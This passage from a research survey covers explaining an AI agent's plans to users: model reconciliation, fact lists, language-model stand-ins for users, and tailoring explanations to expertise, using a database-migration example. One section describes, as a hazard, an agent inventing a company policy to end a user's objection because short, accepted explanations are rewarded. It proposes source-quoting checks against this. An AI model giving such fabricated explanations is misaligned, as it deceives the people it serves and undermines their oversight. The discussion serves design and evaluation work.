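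Graduate students with expertise in PDDL found the errors, so the study shows that GPT-4 could apply corrections, but not that ordinary users can spot what needs correcting. Suppose a draft of the migration model leaves out both preconditions of `migrate`, and the engineer who doesn't know about them reviews it. She will approve the draft, and the planner will return "migrate" at a cost of 3, which is the plan she expected. The task model and the user model will then agree even though both lack the preconditions.

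Other evidence can catch errors that a reviewer misses because they have the same misunderstanding. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a method that revises a draft planning domain using known plans and landmarks (facts that every plan must make true at some point). If someone supplies `backup-exists` as a landmark of the migration, a program can reject any draft that allows a plan without a backup.

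Translating goals is easier for language models than writing actions. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on informal goals written by video game testers. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from the limits of what the task model could express.

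### Choosing the most likely correction

When a task model is wrong, many changes may fix it, but most of them make no sense. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, give the example of a traveller who cannot reach a certain city. They list 20 single changes that would each make the trip possible. Only two of these start a bus or taxi service between neighbouring cities. The others include running taxis between distant cities and having the traveller start somewhere else. A search program treats all 20 as equally good, but a language model might be able to pick out the plausible ones.

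The same problem arises in explanation when the system doesn't know what the user believes. The engineer could be objecting because she lacks any one of several facts, and the system has to guess which. Caglar and colleagues treat explanation as a related problem in which the system changes the user's model, but they tested only repairs to task models.

The researchers compared three ways of using a language model to find repairs. The language model can propose a repair by itself. A search program can find repairs that work, and the language model can then pick the most reasonable one. Or the language model can rank 20 possible changes by how reasonable they are, and the search program can then look for a working combination that favours the higher-ranked changes. They also considered having the language model guide every step of the search, but left this out because it would take too much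 computation.

To create the tests, they took solvable tasks from five domains and deleted between one and four facts from the starting state, so that a sensible repair always existed. In one version the task no longer had any plan, and in the other a particular plan could no longer run. A repair was sound if it fixed this problem. It counted as reasonable if it used only changes that the researchers had classed as realistic for that domain. The results for GPT-4 were:

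| | No plan exists: sound | Sound and reasonable | Given plan can't run: sound | Sound and reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 399 of 564 | 136 | 493 of 563 | 264 |
| Search proposes, GPT-4 picks | 464 of 564 | 81 | 258 of 563 | 164 |
| GPT-4 ranks, search picks | 270 of 564 | 56 | 375 of 563 | 278 |

The totals in the middle row are sums of the paper's results for each domain, because its printed totals (198 and 170 sound repairs) don't match them. The difference affects the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 alone outperformed both combinations. When no plan existed, letting the search propose repairs produced more sound repairs than GPT-4 alone, though fewer reasonable ones. When a given plan couldn't run, having GPT-4 rank the changes first produced a slightly higher number of reasonable repairs than GPT-4 alone.

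In every case, at most half of the tasks received a repair that was both sound and reasonable. One sample response in the paper places the traveller in three cities at once and still leaves no route to the destination. Caglar and colleagues suggest adding a validator to the language model. The validator would reject this response but accept an absurd repair that worked. GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4. When no plan existed, only 9 of GPT-3.5's 276 sound repairs were reasonable.

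Newer models choose repairs far better. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) used a different test, with 12 standard domains in which preconditions and effects had been randomly added or removed. A repair had to make certain plans work and others fail at a specified step. The paper also compared each proposed repair with the true one using the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed changes that were correct with the share of correct changes that were proposed.

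The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87, compared with 0.49 for a symbolic method that looks for the smallest repair that passes every test. GLM 5.2 did not see the tests and relied on clues such as the names of actions. Its repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain, while the symbolic method's repairs pass all of them by design. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did see the tests, had the highest average of the language models, at 92%. Because the domains are public, the models may also have memorized some of the correct versions from their training data.

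The symbolic method's low F1 score shows that the smallest change that worked often wasn't the true one. Model reconciliation also looks for the smallest change that works, so it may have the same problem, although the errors to be repaired here were random and people's errors may follow different patterns. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend using a language model to rank likely repairs and a symbolic program to guarantee that the chosen repair passes the tests. Similarly, an explainer could use a language model to guess which fact the user lacks, and the task model to check that the fact is true and rules out her alternative.

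### When the agent has only text

Many agents have only instructions, memory notes, tool descriptions and the conversation to work from, and their users are often mistaken. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) annotated real conversations with coding agents and found that about 47% of user instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents recognised and adapted to the problem in only 19.1% of those cases. In the paper's example, a user sees an error about a missing module and asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing.

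A mistaken request gives the agent something to compare with the facts. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) points out that many methods for finding misunderstandings in conversation look for a visible trace, such as a hesitation. But some misunderstandings leave none. If the agent reports that "the backup is done", the engineer may think of last night's scheduled backup while the agent means one it has just made, and both would agree with the sentence. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that such hidden differences could often be identified only after a correction, a contradiction or a failed task.

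*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which either the robot or the person may be missing facts. Reconciliation begins when the person interrupts, or when the person does something the robot didn't expect and the robot asks why. A language model reads the person's reply and decides who is missing which facts. If the robot is missing a fact, another language model updates the robot's task model and the robot reports the change. If the person is missing a fact, the robot states it and asks the person to repeat it in their own words.

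In the migration example, the agent might know that the migration needs a backup, requires writes to be disabled, and drops the old index. The engineer also knows about the backup requirement, and knows that a nightly report uses the old index. Only by combining what they know can they work out that the migration will break the report.

Moorman and colleagues measure progress by edit distance, the number of facts that must change to make two sets identical. The correct set here contains all four facts, so the engineer starts at a distance of 2 from it, the agent starts at 1, and they start at 3 from each other. This measure gives every fact equal weight, although the one about the report may matter most.

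Combining the two sets gives the right answer only because neither contains an error. The framework's planned evaluation covers only cases like this, where the facts are correct but incomplete. If the agent believes that writes must be off and the engineer believes they can stay on, the combined set contradicts itself and someone has to find out who is right. Moorman and colleagues proposed a user study around hosting a dinner party, but the paper reports no results. Their robot still plans with PDDL, so a text-only agent would need a replacement for it.

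### Using fact lists for the migration

A fact list is a workable substitute for a complete model. It is a table of statements that matter to the plan, showing what the agent believes about each one, what the user believes, and the source of each belief. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests something similar for the user's side, an organised record of what the user has said they understand and where they are confused.

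Suppose the agent plans to back up, stop writes, migrate and resume writes. The engineer objects: "We have last night's backup, so just migrate. You don't have to stop writes since last week's upgrade." The list might then be:

| Fact | Agent | Agent's source | Engineer | Engineer's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration needs a backup | Yes | Tool description | Yes | Implied by her message |
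| A usable backup exists | No | Listing of the backup folder | Yes | Her message |
| Migration needs writes off | Yes | Memory note from March | No | Her message |
| Migration drops the old index | Yes | Tool description | Unknown | None |

"Unknown" has to be a separate value, because the engineer's silence about the index doesn't mean she knows about it. A program compares the two columns and finds contradictions about the existing backup and writes. The agent then looks for evidence on each. The backup log shows that last night's job failed, so the engineer was wrong about the backup. According to the tool's current documentation, it has allowed live migration since the upgrade, so the agent was wrong about writes.

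The new plan is to back up and then migrate, at a cost of 4 instead of 7. The agent can explain: "Last night's backup failed, so I'll make a new one first. You're right about writes; my note was from before the upgrade. The migration will also drop the old index." The engineer can reply that the nightly report needs that index, which adds a row the agent could not have written.

The closest test of this idea used two agents instead of an agent and a user. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one language model set subgoals in grid puzzles and another carry them out. Both models filled in the same short list of facts about the puzzle from a fixed set of values, and a program compared their answers. The answers contradicted each other at least once in 85% of the failed runs analysed. Pausing to let both models see and discuss the contradictions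 raised the success rate on one set of puzzles from 38.6% to 54.4%.

The comparison finds disagreements but misses errors that both sides share. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave the models the true facts from the puzzle, which raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. For the same reason, the migration agent should check the documentation and logs instead of relying only on agreement with the engineer.

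A user is also unlikely to fill in a form, so a language model would have to fill in the engineer's column from her messages, and it could misread them. Before acting on a contradiction, the agent should show her the entry and ask, "You're saying migration no longer needs writes turned off. Is that right?"

### What a fact list cannot prove

In the original migration example, a program could prove that two facts were enough to correct the engineer's misunderstanding. With only a list of facts, no program can calculate which plan she now expects, because the list doesn't describe each action's effects or cost. Her beliefs may match the agent's on every listed fact while she still assumes there is a hot-swap tool, which nobody put on the list.

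The agent also can't use a list to show that a correction is minimal. With the task model, it could prove that the old index was irrelevant to the engineer's objection, but with only the list, it must rely on a general rule, such as always mentioning deleted data.

The revised plan shows how a missing row can cause harm. Writes now stay on, so the backup will again miss recent data. None of the four rows covers the backup's age, and the comparison would not reveal that this row is missing.

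The agent can get some assurance that its corrections worked by asking the engineer what she now expects it to do. If she answers "back up, then migrate", they probably did, though she might give the right answer for a wrong reason. Having her repeat a fact, as Moorman and colleagues suggest, is weaker evidence, since she can repeat it without understanding what follows from it. When a mistake would be serious, a builder can turn the disputed rows into a small task model, as for a single foil, and have a planner check the result.

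### When the agent is the one who is mistaken

Besch and colleagues also let the user correct the robot, which classical model reconciliation doesn't allow. If the robot explains that the microwave is closed and the user replies, "But the microwave is open!", the robot overwrites its record and treats the action as possible. If the user insists that an object is present, a vision-language model looks for it in the camera image and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the robot adds the object anyway and asks the user to guide the arm to it. Users can't teach the robot new object types or actions this way, because that usually takes an expert.

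It is sensible for the robot to accept the user's word about the microwave when she can see it and the robot's sensors have failed. The same rule would be bad for the migration agent, which would have accepted that last night's backup existed and migrated without one. How to settle a disagreement depends on the kind of fact. The engineer has the final say on her own goals and preferences, such as whether a pause in service is acceptable. The agent can run a query to check the current state of the system. To find out what a tool requires, it can read the current documentation or try the action on a copy.

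When no evidence is available in time, the agent can look for a plan that works whichever side is right. If nobody can confirm that the upgrade allows live migration, stopping writes adds 3 to the plan's cost but works in either case, and the agent can give the engineer that reason.

A correction also has to fix the source of the mistake. If the agent changes its plan but keeps the memory note from March, it will stop writes again at the next migration, and the engineer will have to correct it again.

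### Corrections that satisfy without being true

In model reconciliation, every correction has to come from the agent's model. Caglar and colleagues point out that without this restriction, the same method can generate false explanations, or "lies". A text-only agent has no task model to enforce the restriction. If a builder asks a language model for the shortest statement that would make the engineer accept the original four-step plan, it could answer, "Company policy requires a backup and a pause in writes before every migration." That would end her objection whether or not such a policy exists. The honest explanation needed two facts, so a system that rewards short explanations and user acceptance would favour the invented policy.

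Agents can also spread false facts in conversation without trying to persuade anyone. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) studied agents that exchanged information about their surroundings. Between 60% and 69% of the objects they mentioned were hallucinated. When the agents talked, their beliefs overlapped less than their observations did, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers left out the hallucinated objects, the beliefs overlapped more than the observations, by up to 0.19.

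A builder can restore part of the missing restriction by letting the agent use a fact in an explanation only if its row contains a quote from a document, a tool result or the user. A program can confirm that the quoted passage exists, but a person or another model still has to judge whether it supports the fact. The agent's own memory notes should count only as leads to check, because they may contain earlier hallucinations. Under this rule, the agent could not cite the company policy unless it found the document.

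## Using a language model to predict what the user will understand

In a fact list, most of the user's column starts out as "unknown", and the assistive robot learns what its user believes only when she asks a question. A language model can stand in for the user and guess what she believes earlier. Before the agent shows anyone its plan, the system describes the user to the language model and asks how that person would respond.

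### The procedure

For the migration, the builder might describe the user as "a support manager who knows the database is moving to a new layout tonight but has not read the migration tool's documentation." The system adds the plan, a draft explanation, and a question with a fixed answer format, such as "Would she expect the agent to stop writes? Answer yes or no, and name any fact she is missing." If the stand-in's answer is no, and the missing fact is that the migration needs writes off, the system adds that fact to the explanation and repeats the question.

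The question can be about the user's beliefs, expectations or reactions:

| Estimate | Question for the stand-in | How to check it with the real user |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Does she know that customers can't save during the migration? | Ask her what customers will be able to do |
| Expectations | What does she expect the agent to do after the backup? | Have her predict the next step |
| Reactions | Will she accept this explanation, object or ask for more? | Record what she does |

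A stand-in can be good at one of these and bad at another. The manager may know that writes have to stop but expect the agent to wait until midnight, or may be surprised by the pause but not object to it.

The stand-in estimates only how the user will receive an explanation, so each revision must pass the same checks against the task model or the execution record as the first version. Otherwise the system could settle on a false explanation like the invented company policy.

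### An early test with robots

*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could judge a robot's behaviour as a human observer would. This requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or intends and keep it separate from one's own knowledge.

The study used four kinds of behaviour. Explicable behaviour matches what the observer expects, legible behaviour reveals the robot's goal, predictable behaviour reveals the rest of the plan, and obfuscatory behaviour hides the goal. The study had 20 situations, one of each kind for each of five domains (a block-carrying robot called Fetch, a rover on a grid, the design of a grid, search and rescue, and a shipping port). Each situation came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the observer would find the plan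 legible, and a multiple-choice question about the reason.

One hundred people, 20 per domain, answered the same questions. Depending on the domain, they gave the researchers' intended answer 69% to 74% of the time on the two-way questions, but only 30% to 60% of the time for explicable behaviour. In one situation, Fetch tucks in its arms and lowers itself before it carries a block. The researchers expected observers to find these movements unnecessary, but 70% of participants answered that the plan was what they would expect. A language model standing in for the user would have been wrong about most participants in this situation if it had given the intended answer.

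GPT-4 did well on the plain prompts. It matched GPT-3.5 on predictable behaviour and beat it on the other three kinds. Participants rated its written reasons between 3.47 and 4.23 out of 5 on average, depending on the kind of behaviour. A statistical test found no significant difference between the distributions of its answers and the participants' answers. But the test compares only the overall distributions, so it would not detect whether GPT-4 and the participants were right about different situations.

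GPT-4's performance broke down in three further tests:

| Test | What changed | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | The prompt gained details that should not affect the answer, such as a label calling the robot "not a legible agent" | Fewer correct answers for all four kinds of behaviour |
| Inconsistent belief | The observer cannot see the robot, so the correct answer is "can't say" | 1 of 20 correct |
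| Conviction | The same prompt ten times, at the highest randomness setting | Answers switched between yes and no |

The conviction result is the weakest of the three because a model's answers are likely to vary on its most random setting. The inconsistent-belief result is the most serious for anyone who wants to use a model as a stand-in for the user, because GPT-4 kept judging the plan on behalf of someone who could not see it.

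Another 20 people watched videos of a real Fetch robot, and 90% found its behaviour legible. When the robot had a label in print too small to read, 85% still did. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "can't say". The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven, because these participants experienced the blur themselves, while GPT-4 had only read that an observer couldn't see. The researchers also gave the blurred frames, in four different samples, to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In three of them, it answered that it could not see the robot clearly but still called the plan legible.

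### What newer models can do

Newer models do much better on theory-of-mind tests. In the classic false-belief test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. To pass, the model must predict that the character will look where they left it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini all passed this test. Only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the harder version, which asks what one character believes about another's belief.

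The researchers also wrote 14 new tasks with small changes that alter the answer. Claude got 10 right when it reasoned before answering and 7 when it didn't. In one task, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look on the chest, but someone who pictured the room would presumably expect him to see the flower as he came in. Every model failed this task and its companion version. A model used to predict what an engineer understands could make the same mistake by assuming she doesn't know that writes are off when her dashboard shows it.

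De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to models finding the correct answer more reliably, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. Other results are also uneven. In *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 73.3 and 91.0 on seven types of test. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, found that a series of open-weight models had improved at reading comprehension without a comparable improvement in theory of mind.

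A perfect score can be a problem for a stand-in because real users are less consistent. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom on the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to let what they know affect their predictions of what others will do. GPT-5 did not show this tendency. It gave close to 100% probability to the correct answer, the place where the character had reason to look, whatever other information it had. An engineer who knows about the pause in service may assume that the support team knows too, and a stand-in that never makes this error would not predict her mistake.

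### How well simulated users match real ones

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) report the most favourable evidence on using language models to judge explanations. They adapted five published studies in which people had used explanations of an AI system, for example to learn about blood alcohol levels or decide whether to watch a recommended film. They replaced the participants with fourteen language models and measured how closely each model's ranking of the types of explanation matched the human ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B the lowest, 0.31.

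Kenny and colleagues compare rankings because a stand-in can rank explanations correctly even when its ratings are off. Let h_A and h_B be the average human ratings of two explanations, and e_A and e_B the stand-in's errors on them. The stand-in is certain to keep the order if

|e_A − e_B| < |h_A − h_B|.

Suppose users rate the clarity of a migration explanation at 4.0 out of 5 when it includes the reason for the pause and 3.0 when it doesn't, while a language model standing in for them gives 4.8 and 4.3. The model's ratings are too high by 0.8 and 1.3. Because these errors differ by only 0.5, less than the real gap of 1.0, the model still ranks the better explanation first. But it rates the worse one at 4.3, higher than users rated even the better one. A builder can therefore use such a stand-in to choose between drafts but not to decide whether a draft is good enough.

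None of the five studies involved plans, and their correlations should be interpreted with care. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would match the human order one time in six. In the blood alcohol study, eight of the 14 models matched that order, when about two would be expected to do so by chance. In a fourth study, on advice to rejected loan applicants, the score measures whether models were less willing to follow more demanding advice. It doesn't compare their ratings with people's ratings of the same advice.

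Language models have done worse at predicting whether people will rely on an answer. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested them on an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best model's estimates of how often people relied on the system were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subject areas, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and the researchers estimate that repeating the human study would give an error of 3.5. They tested older open models, so current ones may do better.

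Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of people and simulated users as judges of an agent's behaviour, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers of an airline or shop agent in 165 tasks and rate the agent afterwards, then compared them with 31 simulated users. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, which covers both behaviour and ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

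The simulators rated the agent too positively. GPT-5.1's ratings were too high by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed. More capable models were not reliably better stand-ins for people. Among the 16 simulators in the main results, Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model with the third-lowest overall similarity score, gave the ratings closest to people's. Simulators were better at reproducing how often the agent succeeded. GPT-4o's error on this measure was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people, although its writing style was among the least human.

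### Errors to look for

A language model standing in for the user may know things the user doesn't. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which an assistant had disputed or endorsed something the user believed, and had language models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of the disputes and 8.2% of the endorsements. The main simulator, gpt-6-luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

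The simulator reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that another model judged to be false, the simulator objected 58.1% of the time and real users 12.2%. In one case, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. After the assistant agreed, the real user repeated the argument, while the simulator, playing the same user, told the assistant that the argument was wrong. In the migration example, a simulated support manager might object that a backup made before writes stop could miss data, even though the real manager has never thought about it.

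Telling the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew partly helped. The rate at which it objected to false claims that the user held fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but the rate at which it objected to wrong challenges from the assistant hardly changed (53.7% to 52.0%). Other simulators followed the human pattern more closely. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more after disputes than after endorsements, as people did, but about twice as often as people in both cases. Language models labelled all the reactions and the correctness of the claims, and two of them agreed only moderately about correctness (kappa of 0.52), so the exact percentages are uncertain. A builder can test a simulator for excess knowledge by asking it a few questions that the described user should get wrong.

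A single stand-in can also hide differences between users. In Verma and colleagues' two-way questions, the most common answer to each of the 20 situations accounts for 75% of participants' answers on average. A stand-in that gives one answer per situation can therefore agree with at most 75% of them. Running it many times doesn't solve this. Kenny and colleagues point out that variation between a model's outputs doesn't reproduce variation between people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that evaluations with simulated users obscure differences between demographic groups. Separate descriptions for the engineer and the support manager are a first step, but the builder still has to compare predictions with real judgments for each group.

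Stand-ins may show too little surprise. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and lacked real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they changed approach instead of complaining. This looks like the opposite of Huang's result, but Zhou's customers pursued assigned goals, while Huang's users were defending their own opinions. The direction of the error evidently depends on the task as well as the model. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulator can match every statistic about how people communicate and still get their decision wrong. To test for missing surprise, a builder can add a step to a plan that almost anyone would question, such as deleting all the old backups first, and see whether the stand-in reacts.

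Finally, the stand-in may agree with the agent because both are the same language model. If the agent wrongly assumes that migration always requires disabling writes, a stand-in with the same training may make the same assumption and find the explanation obvious. Some evaluations use one model for both roles. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini played both the user and the assistant and also scored how realistic the simulated user was, although the researchers compared its scores with human labels. A builder can use a model from a different family as the stand-in and compare how often it and the agent's own model accept explanations with planted errors. If the agent's own model accepts many more of them, its approval is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

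### Checking predictions against real users

A builder should validate the language model that stands in for the user on the same judgment it will make in use. For example, if the system will use the model to decide which steps need an extra sentence of explanation, the builder should test how well it predicts which steps users find surprising.

The builder first chooses the prompt, user descriptions and language model using judgments from one set of users. A different set of users then judges new steps without seeing the predictions. The test needs new users because someone who judged ten steps during development will probably judge the next ten similarly. If the deployed system takes a majority vote of five runs, the test should do the same.

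Suppose 100 users each judge one step, with these results:

| | User surprised | User not surprised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in predicted surprise | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Stand-in predicted no surprise | 14 | 76 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The stand-in agreed with the users in 6 + 76 = 82 cases, or 82%. But most steps surprise nobody, so much of this agreement would happen by chance. If the stand-in had spread its 10 predictions of surprise at random, the expected agreement would be

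0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.74.

Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the stand-in gained:

(0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31.

The stand-in agreed with the users 82% of the time, which is barely better than always predicting "no surprise". That would have given 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.

In use, the system would add four sentences that nobody needed, which does little harm, but it would leave 14 of the 20 surprised users without an explanation. The stand-in catches an estimated 30% of surprised users, with a wide 95% interval of about 15% to 52% because there were only 20 of them. A more precise estimate would require more surprised users, and adding routine steps to the test would increase the total number of steps without supplying many.

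If failing to explain a surprising step is worse than adding an unneeded sentence, the builder can have the system explain a step whenever at least one of the five runs predicts surprise. The builder would need to test this rule on new users, because the table above would overstate how well a rule chosen from it works.

The builder also needs to know how often people agree with each other. If a second user with the same job shares the first one's judgment only 85% of the time, a stand-in that knows only the job description can't be expected to do much better. Zhou and colleagues collected three separate batches of human judgments partly to measure this agreement. The comparison should also include the same language model without the user description. If leaving the description out makes no difference, the stand-in is judging the step without using the description.

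Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses from a model reproduced, on average, 93.4% of the pairwise orderings in that model's full results, and 300 responses reproduced 96.7%. A model's answers can stabilize this quickly on the wrong ranking, so extra runs don't reduce the number of real users needed. A new version of the language model also needs a new test, since its errors may differ.

### When to ask the user instead

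Asking people can cost less than expected. Verma and colleagues' participants spent about six minutes on 12 questions and earned $9 an hour, which is $0.90 per person, or 7.5 cents per answer, before any platform fees. Engineers who know the system would cost far more, but a builder who wants lay users' reactions to a few explanations can get them for less than it would cost to develop a language-model stand-in.

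When the user is already in the conversation, asking them one question usually takes less time than using the stand-in. Validating the stand-in on 100 judgments at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes of users' time. If each prediction saves a user a 10-second question, the stand-in has to replace 300 questions before it saves any time, and some of its predictions will be wrong. An agent that migrates one database a month would take years to replace that many questions.

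An open question such as "What will customers be able to do during the migration?" shows what the support manager believes. If she answers that they can carry on as normal, the agent needs to explain that writes have to stop. Asking "Did you know that writes have to stop?" gives her the answer, and she may say yes to avoid looking uninformed.

A stand-in for the user is more useful before any user is involved, when a builder wants to narrow dozens of draft explanations to the best few to show people. It can also help an agent decide when to interrupt the user with a question. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, the model's preference between two simulated users matched the human label 80.5% of the time when its scores differed by one point, and 97.4% when they differed by at least three. If a builder's own validation shows the same pattern, the agent can act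 on large predicted differences and ask the user about small ones. It should still ask before any step that no one can undo, such as dropping the old index, even when the predicted difference is large.

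## Adjusting the detail to the user's expertise

A support manager, a developer and a database administrator may all ask what the agent will do during the migration, and one explanation rarely suits all three. The agent can choose different facts for each reader, or put the same facts in different words. Planning researchers have mostly worked on choosing the facts. With state abstraction, for instance, an explanation includes a fact only if the answer to the user's question depends on it.

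The builder of a language-model agent is more likely to add "explain this to a beginner" to the prompt. The model may then change the facts as well as the wording, and nothing checks what it left out. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues similarly told their robot's language model to make a narrative shorter and easier to read while keeping its meaning, but didn't specify which details it could drop.

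Neither approach reliably warns the user of risks. If the manager asks why the agent doesn't leave writes enabled, state abstraction leaves out the loss of the old index because it is irrelevant to her question.

### Choosing the facts before writing the text

A builder can separate the choice of facts from the writing:

1. List the facts about the plan that a verifier, a trial run or a document supports.
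2. Mark those that every reader must see, such as irreversible steps, costs and interruptions.
3. For each reader, add the facts that answer their question or that their job requires.
4. Have the language model write each version from the selected facts only.
5. Check each version against the list.

*Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) supports a similar division of labour, in which knowledgeable staff control the content and language models help with the wording.

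Suppose the agent plans to stop writes, back up, migrate and resume writes. Each unit of cost is $100, and a trial run on a copy of the database took 20 minutes. The list might be:

| Fact | Source | Administrator | Developer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can't save for about 20 minutes | Trial run | Always | Always | Always |
| Migration drops the old index, which the nightly report needs, and no step restores it | Task model, report code | Always | Always | Always |
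| The job costs $700 | Task model | Always | Always | Always |
| Migration can't run while writes are on | Tool documentation | Yes | Yes | If she asks |
| Migration can't run without a backup | Tool documentation | Yes | No | No |
| Writes stop before the backup, so it misses no data | Plan | Yes | No | No |
| Save requests return an error during the pause | Trial run | No | Yes | No |

The language model could then write:

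- **Administrator:** "I'll stop writes, back up, migrate and resume writes. Migration needs a backup and needs writes off, and stopping writes first means the backup misses nothing. Customers can't save for about 20 minutes. The migration drops the old index, which the nightly report needs, and no step restores it. The job costs $700."
- **Developer:** "Customers can't save for about 20 minutes, and save requests will return an error, because migration can't run while writes are on. It also drops the old index that the nightly report needs, and no step restores it. The job costs $700."
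- **Manager:** "Customers won't be able to save anything for about 20 minutes. Afterwards, the nightly report won't work until someone repairs it. The job costs $700."

The manager's version doesn't mention an index, but it does include what losing the index means for her.

For the final check, let L be everything that follows from the list, M the facts that every reader must see, S the facts selected for this reader and T the claims in the text. The text passes if

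M ∪ S ⊆ T ⊆ L.

Suppose the model had written for the manager, "Saving will pause briefly, then everything will work as before. The job costs $700." The left side catches omissions, such as the missing 20 minutes, and the right side catches additions, such as the claim that everything will work as before, which is false because the nightly report won't.

A better check than searching for key words is to have a person or a second model read only the text and answer fixed questions, such as "Can customers save during the migration?", then compare the answers with the list. A key word search could miss the problem with "Customers may notice a 20-minute delay when saving", which includes the right number but wrongly suggests that their changes will eventually go through.

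### What models change when they know the reader's level

Naming an audience in the prompt doesn't reliably produce text suited to that audience. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Human raters then judged which level each answer suited. They picked the intended level for 50% of the answers, compared with 33% for random guessing, and judged most answers suitable for high school. They picked the intended level for 79% of the answers that the researchers had collected from websites, though this comparison covered only 40 questions.

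That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023. Earlier studies had found similar problems. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle et al., 2026) cites one in which medical text stayed at a 12th-to-14th-grade reading level even after a request to simplify it.

Newer models do respond to the stated level, but unevenly. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had models released in 2025 answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, which increased at every step for 46% of questions, while the number of separate facts did so for 33%. Five versions in random order would show such an increase less than 1% of the time, so the model was clearly following the instruction. But between the two most advanced levels, it increased the jargon for only 55% of questions,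 close to the 50% expected by chance.

Length increased much more consistently, with DeepSeek-V3.1 writing a longer answer at every step for 99% of questions. Longer answers sometimes had fewer facts and less jargon because the model used the extra space to elaborate. A builder therefore can't use an answer's length to judge how many facts or how much jargon it contains.

A model may also leave out facts when nobody has asked it to adapt. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) sent six commercial models questions about quitting smoking, each preceded by a short self-description. They counted how many of seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and prescription drugs, each answer mentioned. In five of the six models, self-described experts received fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with an average of 4.17 for novices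 and 2.74 for experts. One of its answers to a self-described lung specialist who smoked mentioned only two.

The described users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so the cause could be something other than expertise. Still, if an administrator mentions her job, the explanation could leave out the index as something she already knows about. She may know how indexes work without knowing that this migration drops one.

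Yousefi and colleagues also tested a prompt that listed core facts every user should receive when relevant but let the models choose the wording. Excluding a question about pregnancy, where the correct advice differs, the number of facts rose clearly in four models but fell from 6.14 to 5.53 in Grok 4.3. Grok's answers became about half as long, and the share that mentioned health risks dropped from 83% to 63%, although the prompt required them. The gap between novices and experts narrowed in only three of the five models that had one. The finished text therefore still needs to be checked for the facts the prompt requires.

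The study scored answers by keyword search, so it counted a drug as mentioned whether the answer recommended it or warned against it. Under the prompt, most models named drugs to pregnant users only to warn against them.

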